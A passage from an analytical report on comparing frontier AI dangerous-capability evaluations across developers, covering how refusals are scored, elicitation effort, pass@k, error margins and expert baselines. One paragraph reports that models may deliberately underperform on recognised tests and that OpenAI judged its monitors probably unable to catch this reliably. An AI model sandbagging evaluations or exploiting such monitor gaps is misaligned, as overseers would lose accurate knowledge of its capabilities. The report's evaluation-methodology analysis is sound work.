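If both developers count refusals as wrong, B scores 50% and looks much less capable than A. If both count them as right, B scores 83% and looks more capable. With a threshold of 80%, B would then need extra safeguards and A would not. Dropping the refusals gives B 75%, the same as A, but only because the questions B refused happened to be of average difficulty. If B could have correctly answered only ten of the 20 questions it refused, but the same number overall, it would have got 35 of the other 40 right, or 87.5%.

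Agreeing on a rule therefore isn't enough when refusal rates differ widely. It also helps to know what each developer counts as a refusal. OpenAI includes "safe completions", in which the model responds but holds back part of the answer. Another evaluator might mark the same response as wrong.

### What a reader can work out when the rule is missing

When a developer publishes both raw and adjusted scores, the score the model would have reached by answering every question lies between them. For Astra on the tacit-knowledge test, the range is 38 to 54 correct answers, which is too wide to show whether the model would fall above or below the threshold of 48.

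A second version of the same model can narrow the range. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra but refuses less, and its scores of 78.3% and 85.0% correspond to 47 and 51 correct answers. The threshold of 48 is still between those two counts, so it remains unclear whether the underlying model passes.

Sometimes a developer gives a score and a refusal rate without saying how it counted refusals. If the score is s and the refusal rate is r, the score the model would have received if it had refused nothing lies between s − r and s + r. For a reported score of 70% with 10% refusals, that score could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. If the developer counted refusals as wrong, the range narrows to 70–80%, and if it counted them as right, the range narrows to 60–70%.

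If a system card gives the rule for scoring refusals but not the refusal rate, the published score is a minimum estimate of the model's capability when refusals count as wrong and a maximum when they count as right. If it gives neither, the score sets no limit. These limits apply only to the version tested and to the effort the developer put into testing, since better tools or prompts might have produced more correct answers.

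The way refusals are counted can change which model appears to score higher, as the virology results show. Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 on the Virology Capabilities Test. If the questions and format matched OpenAI's, Astra would be about two points behind on its raw score, about five points ahead on its adjusted score, and level on the score that SecureBio calculated by excluding refusals. Anthropic's figure may also come from the helpful-only snapshot, which would have refused very little. The two companies' results do not support a ranking of the models.

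A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose without refusing. To check for this, OpenAI told Astra to underperform and measured whether its monitors detected it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. Anthropic had another model look for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy in 1,000 test transcripts from several snapshots, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

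### The proposal to publish results before and after safeguards

One way to avoid guessing about refusals is to test the same model with and without its safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) proposed that developers report both sets of results. They define the "pre-mitigation" model strictly, as one that refuses nothing. If training has mixed safety and other goals so thoroughly that no such version exists, they say the developer should make a helpful-only one.

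They argue that either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be very dangerous to release as open weights, because users can remove the refusals by further training. A model with no dangerous knowledge may be safe today even if it refuses nothing, but its developer then knows that its safeguards would not be enough for a more capable successor.

Bowen and colleagues tested the idea on four older models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. To measure the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe, and had an automated grader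 judge whether each model complied.

GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. A knowledge test alone would have made the two look equally risky to release to the public. Claude scored 55% on knowledge and Gemini 45%, and both complied about as rarely as o1.

The experiment is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the models. It used only 39 requests, so 10–15% is four to six answers. It also estimates knowledge from multiple-choice questions mild enough to avoid refusals, and these may not require the same knowledge as the dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 models to stop refusing and found that accuracy on the chemistry questions held steady, which gives this approach some support. Astra's uneven results with and without refusals suggest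 that the same may not be true on harder tasks.

One objection to testing a model twice, with and without safeguards, is that a developer needs only one sound argument that the model is safe, either that it lacks the capability or that the safeguards work, and could stop testing there. Bowen and colleagues reply that the other result is still useful for planning. The case for running both tests is stronger for readers comparing developers, because they can't compare one company's evidence of weak capability with another's evidence of reliable refusals. Bowen and colleagues found almost exactly this mismatch in early 2025, when Anthropic reported on low-refusal versions of its models and Google on versions with safeguards. Another objection is that someone could steal a helpful-only model. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage this risk, and they would let companies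 give sensitive details to government bodies and publish only whether a model crossed a threshold.

Uptake of the proposal has been partial. OpenAI published paired results in its o1 system card before the proposal, so later examples may not have resulted from it. The second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers included a request for a comparison of risk with and without safeguards. Outside evaluators now have better access in at least some cases. Bowen and colleagues found that they mainly tested safeguarded models, but OpenAI has since given SecureBio a helpful-only checkpoint of Astra along with two safeguarded configurations.

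Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports how two versions of the model did on a simulated influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well below the ability needed to run such a campaign on its own, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. Anthropic found the helpful-only version of the later Opus 5.5 more capable than that of Opus 5. In Anthropic's separate tests of malicious coding and computer use, run without the extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model compared.

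## Comparing elicitation effort: tools, scaffolds, budgets and attempts

Two developers can run the same questions on equivalent versions of their models, count refusals by the same rule, and still learn little about which model is more capable. One may have given its model web search, 50 million tokens and five tries at each task, while the other allowed one short try with no tools. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and evaluators count them to measure computing effort.)

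Elicitation includes the choice of tools, scaffold, budget and number of attempts, and several of these can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. Reviewers have not yet found a developer report that fully describes its elicitation, so readers have to piece it together from methods paragraphs and footnotes.

### Prompts, reasoning settings, tools and fine-tuning

A prompt can steer a model towards what the grader rewards. On FrontierCode, a coding test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions to avoid unneeded test files, follow the conventions of the existing code and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it did not optimise the wording for the test, but it reports no score without the instructions, so readers can't subtract their effect before comparing Astra with a rival.

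The reasoning setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI's launch post for Astra reports the model's highest score across settings. Like reporting the better score of two model versions, this slightly favours Astra over a rival tested at one fixed setting.

Tools change what a test measures. A model with a Python interpreter and a specialised protein model may score well on a biology task that it could not do alone. In the Astra card, OpenAI says in general terms that it tried various elicitation methods, and gives some conditions for particular tests.

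| Test | Conditions that OpenAI states |
|---|---|
| Virus-shell packaging | Python, web search and a local computing environment |
| Virus and host evolution | Python, sequence-analysis tools and specialised biology models |
| NanoGPT | One H100 graphics processor per trial |
| PostTrainBench Lite | One H100, internet access, stored datasets and five hours |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Up to three submissions, with a test score after each |
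| SRE-Bench | Results for one attempt and for four |
| Expert-supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system | OpenAI's Codex scaffold at "Ultra" effort, web access and up to 64 subagents |

The test in the last row took far more effort than an ordinary benchmark run. Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser build that lacked some protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, the outside firm that also tested Astra's hacking skills, worked without public internet access. No single description of OpenAI's testing covers all of these results, so readers have to compare conditions test by test.

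The same applies to other developers. According to OpenAI, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes modified tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI used the official settings for the Claude scores in its own table. For the dangerous-capability tests in cards from Anthropic, Google and xAI, readers should look for the items in the table above, plus any limit on tokens or turns.

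Fine-tuning goes further than prompts or tools because it changes the model itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers may train their helpful-only models further on the capability of concern, because an attacker might do the same. A model with extra training on virology tasks could easily outscore one that another developer had only prompted, even if the two models started out equally capable.

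### Repeated attempts

Evaluators often let a model try a task several times and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They usually make more than k attempts, because that gives a steadier estimate. If the model succeeds in c of n attempts, the usual estimator for one task is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. So the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts include no success.

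Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten attempts at a hacking task. Its pass@1 is 3/10, or 30%. Its pass@4 is the chance that four attempts picked at random from the ten include at least one success. There are 210 ways to pick four attempts, and 35 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 35/210, or about 83%. A developer could truthfully report either figure for the same ten attempts. To score a whole test, the evaluator averages the results over all the tasks.

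SRE-Bench, a cyber test in the Astra card, has 262 challenges in which a model must work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports two scores for each of its models.

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |

Astra leads Sol by 32.1 points on one attempt and by 30.5 points on four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would increase the lead to 43.3 points, while comparing Astra's single-attempt score with Sol's four-attempt score would reduce it to 19.3. OpenAI gives both scores for both models, so readers can compare them on the same number of attempts. With two cards that each give only one score, a reader could easily make a mismatched comparison.

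Readers can't calculate one column from the other. If each of Sol's attempts had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would solve about 96% of the challenges within four attempts, but it solved only 68.7%. There must therefore be many challenges that Sol almost never solves, and further attempts help little with those. Astra's 99.2% corresponds to 260 of the 262 challenges, so a better model could show almost no improvement on that measure.

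Irregular's results for Astra have a similar gap. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of the ten long hacking tasks in CyScenarioBench at least once, but that its average success rate was 59%. These figures would look like results for two different models if they appeared in different cards.

Evaluators can also combine attempts without using pass@k. For example, OpenAI graded GPT-Rosalind-6 on its most frequent answer, while Google DeepMind reported the proportion of Gemini 3 Pro's answers that were correct. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the right answer four times and two different wrong answers three times each. It would score 40% by Google DeepMind's method and 100% by OpenAI's. If one of the right answers changed to one of those wrong answers, that wrong answer would become the most frequent, and the scores would fall to 30% and zero.

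"Best of four" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a task counts if any of four runs solved it, or that the developer reports the single run with the highest total. If two runs each solve 60 of 100 tasks, the first method gives a score between 60% and 100%, depending on how much their solved tasks overlap, and the second gives 60%.

The realistic rule depends on whether the person using the model can recognise a success. An attacker who tries four exploits can see which one works, so pass@4 is a fair measure of what they could achieve. A novice who gets four different explanations for a failed virology experiment may not be able to tell which is right without going back to the laboratory, so I expect pass@k to overstate the danger more in biology than in cyber.

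### Experiments on scaffolds

Developers' own reports rarely show what a scaffold contributes, because each developer tends to use one per test. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, varied the scaffold and kept the questions the same. GAIA is a test of general assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Starace ran 139 of its questions on five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with three attempts per question and three scaffolds:

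- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- a three-role design, in which the model plans, acts and then rates its own progress
- a two-stage design, in which the model writes a full plan and then carries it out

The choice of scaffold affected Claude Opus 4.7 the most. Its accuracy on the harder questions differed by 28 points between the best and worst scaffold, compared with 6 points for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

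The 28-point gap leaves out attempts affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. ReAct, which did worst with Opus on these questions, also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so tools may explain part of the gap. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning throughout, which developers would not normally do. Even so, 14 points is larger than many of the differences readers take from system cards.

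A much larger experiment found small effects on average. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These tests measure how safely a model behaves, not what harm it could do. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

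Much of the map-reduce effect seems to have come from a change in question format. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies treated it as an open-ended question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests. The effect of map-reduce also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

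The two experiments' results may differ because their tasks require different things. A model can answer a question about bias in a single reply, but it can't do most GAIA tasks without a scaffold that lets it search and open files. Among dangerous-capability tests, virology question sets are closer to the tasks Gringras used, and hacking and AI research tasks are closer to GAIA. Differences in scaffold are therefore probably a bigger problem for comparisons of cyber results than for comparisons of virology scores, where the answer format matters more.

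Some evidence also suggests that models' rankings stay the same when the scaffold changes. Starace cites Ndzomga's study of 33 scaffolds, in which models' scores became harder to predict but their order stayed stable. In Starace's own results, though, the three-role design beat ReAct on harder questions for Anthropic's models but not for the others, so the choice of scaffold can favour one developer's models.

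### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest demonstration of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. It isn't a dangerous-capability test, but the organisation that runs it tested one model under two scaffolds and published both sets of results on the day Astra launched.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter scaffold. The Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, summarising earlier parts of a long session to make room for more.

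| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap is 35.9 points at max and 45.1 at high. The table also shows that the parts of elicitation interact, since the reasoning setting changed scores by up to 45 points with the Standard scaffold but hardly mattered with Provider Adapter. Provider Adapter gave the better results, and each of its runs cost less than the Standard run at the same setting.

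OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a session grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

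News coverage then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and says that TNW's own launch story made the same comparison. With the Standard scaffold, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so Astra still leads, but by 55 points rather than 92.

### Token and time budgets

A budget limits how long a model can work on a task, in tokens, turns, hours or money. When the model reaches the limit, the evaluator records a failure, even if the model was about to succeed. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the company's test of recent browser vulnerabilities with a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% with looser limits.

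The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied elicitation effort most closely in cyber. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

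AISI saw the same pattern on two simulated attacks, one on a corporate network and one on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. AISI also compared models at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens. GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the corporate attack, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. This comparison is much better evidence of progress than two scores with unknown budgets would be.

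An ordinary criminal could afford these budgets. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the pattern holds outside cyber. They evaluated six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. The models could also reconsider and resubmit answers. In half the runs, they received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

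Larger budgets helped substantially on some tests, including FrontierMath and a test of command-line tasks, and less on others. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that every model stopped improving within the usual budget on HealthBench, a medical test. Repeated submission helped on every test in the main experiment. A real user would not get some of that gain, because nobody tells a person which answer to an expert question is correct, although in hacking the target provides that feedback.

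The effect of a larger budget also depends on the kind of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with a test in which models investigate attacks as a defender would. Spending more money and tokens raised success on Cybench but did not meaningfully improve results on the defensive test.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. According to The Decoder, AISI found across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. The tasks that matter most for severe harm tend to be long, so an evaluation with a low budget misses the results most important for safety.

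### Why two lower bounds do not make a ranking

Developers call their results lower bounds because a success proves that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out behaviour that its tests did not. Users also keep finding better methods after release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave a margin for later improvements or treat their results as valid for a limited time.

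A lower bound above the threshold is enough to trigger safeguards, but a comparison between two models needs more. Let s be a model's reported score and u the number of points that the best possible elicitation would add. Model A is more capable than model B on the test if:

s(A) + u(A) > s(B) + u(B)

Readers know the two reported scores but usually not u, the number of points better elicitation could add to each. Since u can't be negative, A is certain to be ahead only if its reported lead is larger than u(B). If A scores 60% and B scores 50%, for example, that means better elicitation could add less than ten points to B's score. On ARC-AGI-3, two settings added 25 points to Sol's score of 13.3%, a gain nobody could have seen from that score alone.

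A score close to 100% leaves little room for improvement, so its u must be small. A developer can also show that u is probably small by publishing a curve of scores against budget that has flattened out. This evidence applies only to the scaffold used, since a better one might raise scores further.

A reported score can also be too high to serve as a lower bound. Contamination can raise it, and so can luck when a developer reports the best of many runs. In both cases, the model may do worse on new tasks of the same kind.

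### Equal budgets or each model's best setup

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which test conditions are fair. ARC Prize argues that a minimal scaffold that favours no provider gives a like-for-like comparison and makes the model responsible for deciding what to remember. OpenAI replies, in effect, that a scaffold that discards reasoning tests its models under conditions nobody uses. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do so.

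OpenAI has a good point about this scaffold, because identical conditions favor a developer that trained its model for them over one that did not. But if each developer chooses its own setup, the result reflects the skill and patience of its engineers as well as the model, and outsiders can't easily separate the two. Even a single careful evaluator doesn't always give every model the same effort. As Starace notes, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of task length and less on the rest.

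Comparing models at equal budgets also requires choosing a unit, such as tokens or dollars. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol for its four attempts at SRE-Bench, so an equal token limit would let Astra do much more. Equal spending may be closer to what an attacker cares about, but prices change. AISI describes a measure from Irregular called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and four succeed, each success costs $50. This measure lets a reader compare models that work in very different ways.

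Even when two models get the same token budget, the size of that budget can determine which one scores higher. Suppose model A solves 40% of tasks with one million tokens and gains five percentage points each time the budget doubles, while model B starts at 30% and gains eight. Their scores are level at about 10 million tokens, and at 50 million B leads by about seven points. An evaluator who tested only at one million tokens would wrongly conclude that A poses the greater risk when used by an attacker willing to spend 50 million.

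A low token limit is sometimes sensible. AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the length of tasks they can complete, because without the cap they succeed too often for the calculation to work. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, but it keeps the results comparable.

The best setup is the better guide for a developer deciding on safeguards, since the Frontier Model Forum advises matching the effort to what a realistic attacker could achieve. Readers comparing developers are better served by McFadyen and colleagues' recommendation to test models at matched budgets over a wide shared range and publish the whole curve. Reporting both would be better still, as ARC Prize now does on its leaderboard, with a label for each scaffold.

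### What developers could publish anyway

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A prompt that gets a model to plan an attack would also help an attacker. OpenAI withheld the product names, detailed configurations and methods from its browser and operating-system tests because some systems might still be vulnerable. A good scaffold is also a commercial product, and a company that spent months improving one is unlikely to want to share it with competitors. A team that finishes its tests days before a launch may also not have had time to record every setting or try several.

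None of these reasons applies to most of the information a reader needs. A developer can state the reasoning setting, the limits on tokens, turns and time, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them without helping anyone build a weapon. It can also safely give a plain list of tools and say whether it fine-tuned the model for the test. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and notes that only some do. If a prompt is sensitive, a developer could withhold the text but say how many versions it tried and how long it spent on them.

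The share of failed attempts that ended because the model ran out of budget would be especially useful. If it is near zero, a larger budget would probably change little, but if it is half, the score may be far too low. *Beyond Success Rate* applies lower spending limits to finished runs by checking whether each success came before the limit. A developer that keeps its logs could do the same to produce a budget curve for every agent test in its system card, without running any new tests.

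## Comparing scores, error margins and baselines

Small gaps between scores are often due to chance, even when the tests, the models and the effort all match. A test contains only some of the questions its authors could have written, and a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Even when a gap is too large to be chance, readers need a baseline to know what either score means. Developers use several kinds, including experts, older models and ordinary software.

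### The margin around one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that nobody has written down. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole set. For questions that are either right or wrong, the standard error of that estimate is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

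GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology questions. The standard error is √(0.5578 × 0.4422 / 322), or 2.8 points, which gives a margin of about ±5.4 points and a range of 50.4% to 61.2%. Astra scored 63.33% on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, with a margin of about ±12 points and a range of 51% to 76%. Halving either margin would require four times as many questions.

The virology margin is probably a little too wide. A score of 55.78% on 322 questions is 179.6 correct answers. Since that isn't a whole number, OpenAI presumably averaged several attempts, which removes some of the noise.

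The formula fails for scores at or near 0% or 100%. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 hard challenges in the second version of Google's "key skills" cyber test, so the formula gives a margin of zero. But a model with a 20% chance of solving each challenge would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time.

Refusals also widen the error margin if the evaluator drops refused questions, because fewer questions are left. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 on two of its biology tests, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher, and both had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If a model refuses 90% of a 200-question test and gets 60% of the rest right, its score depends on 20 questions and has a margin of about ±21 points.

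Error margins can be too narrow when they treat related questions as independent. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory procedures, and a model that misunderstands a procedure may get all three wrong. If the questions were independent, Astra's score of 48.44% would have a margin of ±7.8 points. If the model always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would effectively have only 52 observations and the margin would be ±13.6 points, wide enough to include OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%. The true margin is somewhere between the two. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error.

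The same mistake is easy to make with repeated attempts. An evaluator who asks 60 questions 32 times each has 1,920 answers, and treating them as independent would shrink a margin of 12 points to about two. Mistakes in calculating margins seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct margins would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

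### The margin around a difference

If two developers publish their scores separately, the standard error of the gap combines both errors:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

Anthropic's score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 on the Virology Capabilities Test is 2.2 percentage points above Astra's raw score. If both companies used 322 questions, the margin of error on that gap is ±7.6 points, so Mythos could be about ten points better or Astra about five points better. This range doesn't account for uncertainty about which version of Mythos Anthropic tested or how it counted refusals. The test would need about 3,800 questions for the margin to be as small as the gap.

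Comparing the models question by question can reduce the margin on the gap between their scores, because many of the same questions are easy or hard for both. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 questions and model B solves 50. If A solves everything that B solves and ten more, the gap of ten points has a margin of only ±5.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If instead A solves 30 questions that B misses and B solves 20 that A misses, the same scores give a margin of ±13.7, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

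Miller gives a formula for this paired comparison:

SE(paired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

The new term, r, is the correlation between the two models' results on each question. If r were 0.5, the margin on the gap between Mythos and Astra would fall from 7.6 points to 5.4, which is still too wide to tell the two models apart.

A developer can make paired comparisons between the models in its own card. To do the same across two cards, a reader needs either the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions or each model's result on every question. For a private test, developers could number the questions and publish which ones each model got right or wrong, without revealing the questions.

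Repeated runs reduce only the noise in the model's answers, not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half, but further repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. Under those conditions, a margin of 5.4 points would fall to about 3.8 with four runs and could never go below 3.1.

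A developer can measure some of this noise by running the same model twice. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The library's statistical methods, all decades old, can help developers avoid mistaking this noise for a real difference.

These margins help readers judge narrow record scores, such as one in the GPT-6 Astra card. On Advanced Screening Evasion, a biology test, OpenAI reports that SecureBio recorded a "new high" of 0.728 for Astra's helpful-only version, compared with 0.726 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. Without a margin, a difference of 0.002 is not evidence of improvement. When a card reports many tests, some apparent gains are also due to chance. If two equally capable models take 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one test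 will show a "significant" difference at the 95% level.

None of these calculations covers errors in the test conditions. Counting refusals as correct changed Astra's tacit-knowledge score by 26.7 points, more than twice its error margin.

### What "above expert level" means

OpenAI compares Astra's scores on the four tests for High biological capability with human results, but it sets the thresholds in different ways.

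| Test | Experts | How OpenAI set the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virologists, with a mean score of 22.1% | The 78th percentile, 30.8%, rounded to estimate the 80th | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory experience | The 80th percentile | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD scientists | The 80th percentile | 36.4% |
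| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Experts' combined answers | The consensus score | 80% |

A model that scored 25% on the virology test would beat the average virologist but fall below OpenAI's threshold. One developer could therefore accurately call it "above expert level" while another accurately said the opposite.

The thresholds also have error margins, which are especially wide when the thresholds are based on few people. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-highest score, so the threshold depends heavily on one or two people. Replacing the third-best scientist with a weaker one would have lowered it towards the next score. There is also about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 scientists score below the true 80th percentile of the wider group of experts they represent, so even the top score is not a safe upper limit for that percentile.

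Thirty-six people give a better but still imprecise estimate of the 80th percentile, with a 95% interval running roughly from the 13th-highest score to the third-highest. Astra's 55.78% is so far above 31% that this imprecision probably doesn't matter. Uncertainty might matter on ProtocolQA, where Astra's refusal-adjusted score is 45.37% ± 9.4 points and so could be as high as 54.8%, just above the 54% threshold. OpenAI's finding that Astra is below the threshold is probably right but not certain, even before allowing for the uncertainty in a percentile based on 19 people.

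The 80% threshold for the tacit-knowledge test is easy to confuse with an 80th percentile. OpenAI says it treats the most common expert response to each question as correct, which could mean two things. If it checked those responses against a separate answer key, the threshold is the experts' score as a group, which is usually higher than their individual scores. For example, if 15 people are each right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 79% of the time. If the most common responses were the answer key, the threshold measures agreement with other experts, and a model would lose marks for being right when most experts were wrong.

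OpenAI's tests for Critical don't use human scores. Its preliminary thresholds for the three new tests draw on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, who gave opinions but didn't take the tests. For one of the three, OpenAI also used a statistical baseline built from earlier mutations. On the virus-shell test, it sets the threshold at 0.600 on expert advice and gives a freely available protein model's score, 0.288, for context. A model that misses one of these thresholds isn't necessarily worse than a human expert.

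It is harder to tell which human baselines other developers used. Anthropic says that within a year Claude went from below "world-class experts" to comfortably above them on the virology test. If Anthropic used SecureBio's baseline, those experts are the 36 virologists who averaged 22.1%. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", while its ability to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish is below that of a human professional. An average virologist and a professional hacker may be very different standards, so the two statements don't show that Grok 4 was better at biology than at hacking.

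Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology results only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores from published studies and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven, though, because the experts had taken the test in the strict format and Gemini in the easier single-select format. The same mismatch would exaggerate the lead of OpenAI's o3, which scored 59% in the single-select format, 37 points above the virologists' mean, but 44% in the strict format, only 22 points above it.

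Google has partly moved away from test scores for AI research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although models are automating some parts of it. This finding is about the pace of research, so readers can't convert it into a score on another developer's coding test.

### Choosing which model to compare with

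When there is no human baseline, a new model's score usually appears beside an older model's. Comparing it with an older or weaker model makes progress look faster. In SecureBio's virology scores, Astra is about four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly 14 ahead of o3. A developer would prefer the larger figure when advertising progress and the smaller one when arguing that a release adds little danger.

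The choice of test also affects whether a model appears to have improved. SecureBio also compared Astra with Sol on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where Astra scored 65.9% and Sol 66.5%. A developer that reported only the virology test would show an improvement that doesn't appear on the pathogen test.

Changing the comparator from one measure to the next makes the problem worse. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, criticizes Google for switching between Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and he considers the sycophancy results the clearest case. A new model that is no better than two older ones will beat a single comparator chosen in advance half the time, but will beat at least one of the two about two thirds of the time. A developer that picks the comparator after seeing the results can therefore report more wins even if the model has not improved.

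Google may have had an innocent reason for comparing Argon with different older models on different measures. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the higher version number, while 3.1 Pro comes from a different product line, so each is a reasonable predecessor for some purposes. Google could settle the question by reporting results for both on every measure. Mowshowitz's clearest example also concerns how Argon behaves, not what it can do, so it doesn't show that Google chose comparison models selectively for its dangerous-capability tests.

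Comparisons with rivals can also be unfair because they use outdated scores. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies have sometimes done this when reporting general capability results, and they worry that the practice could spread to safety testing. A reader can check the date and version of the rival model before accepting a claimed lead.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

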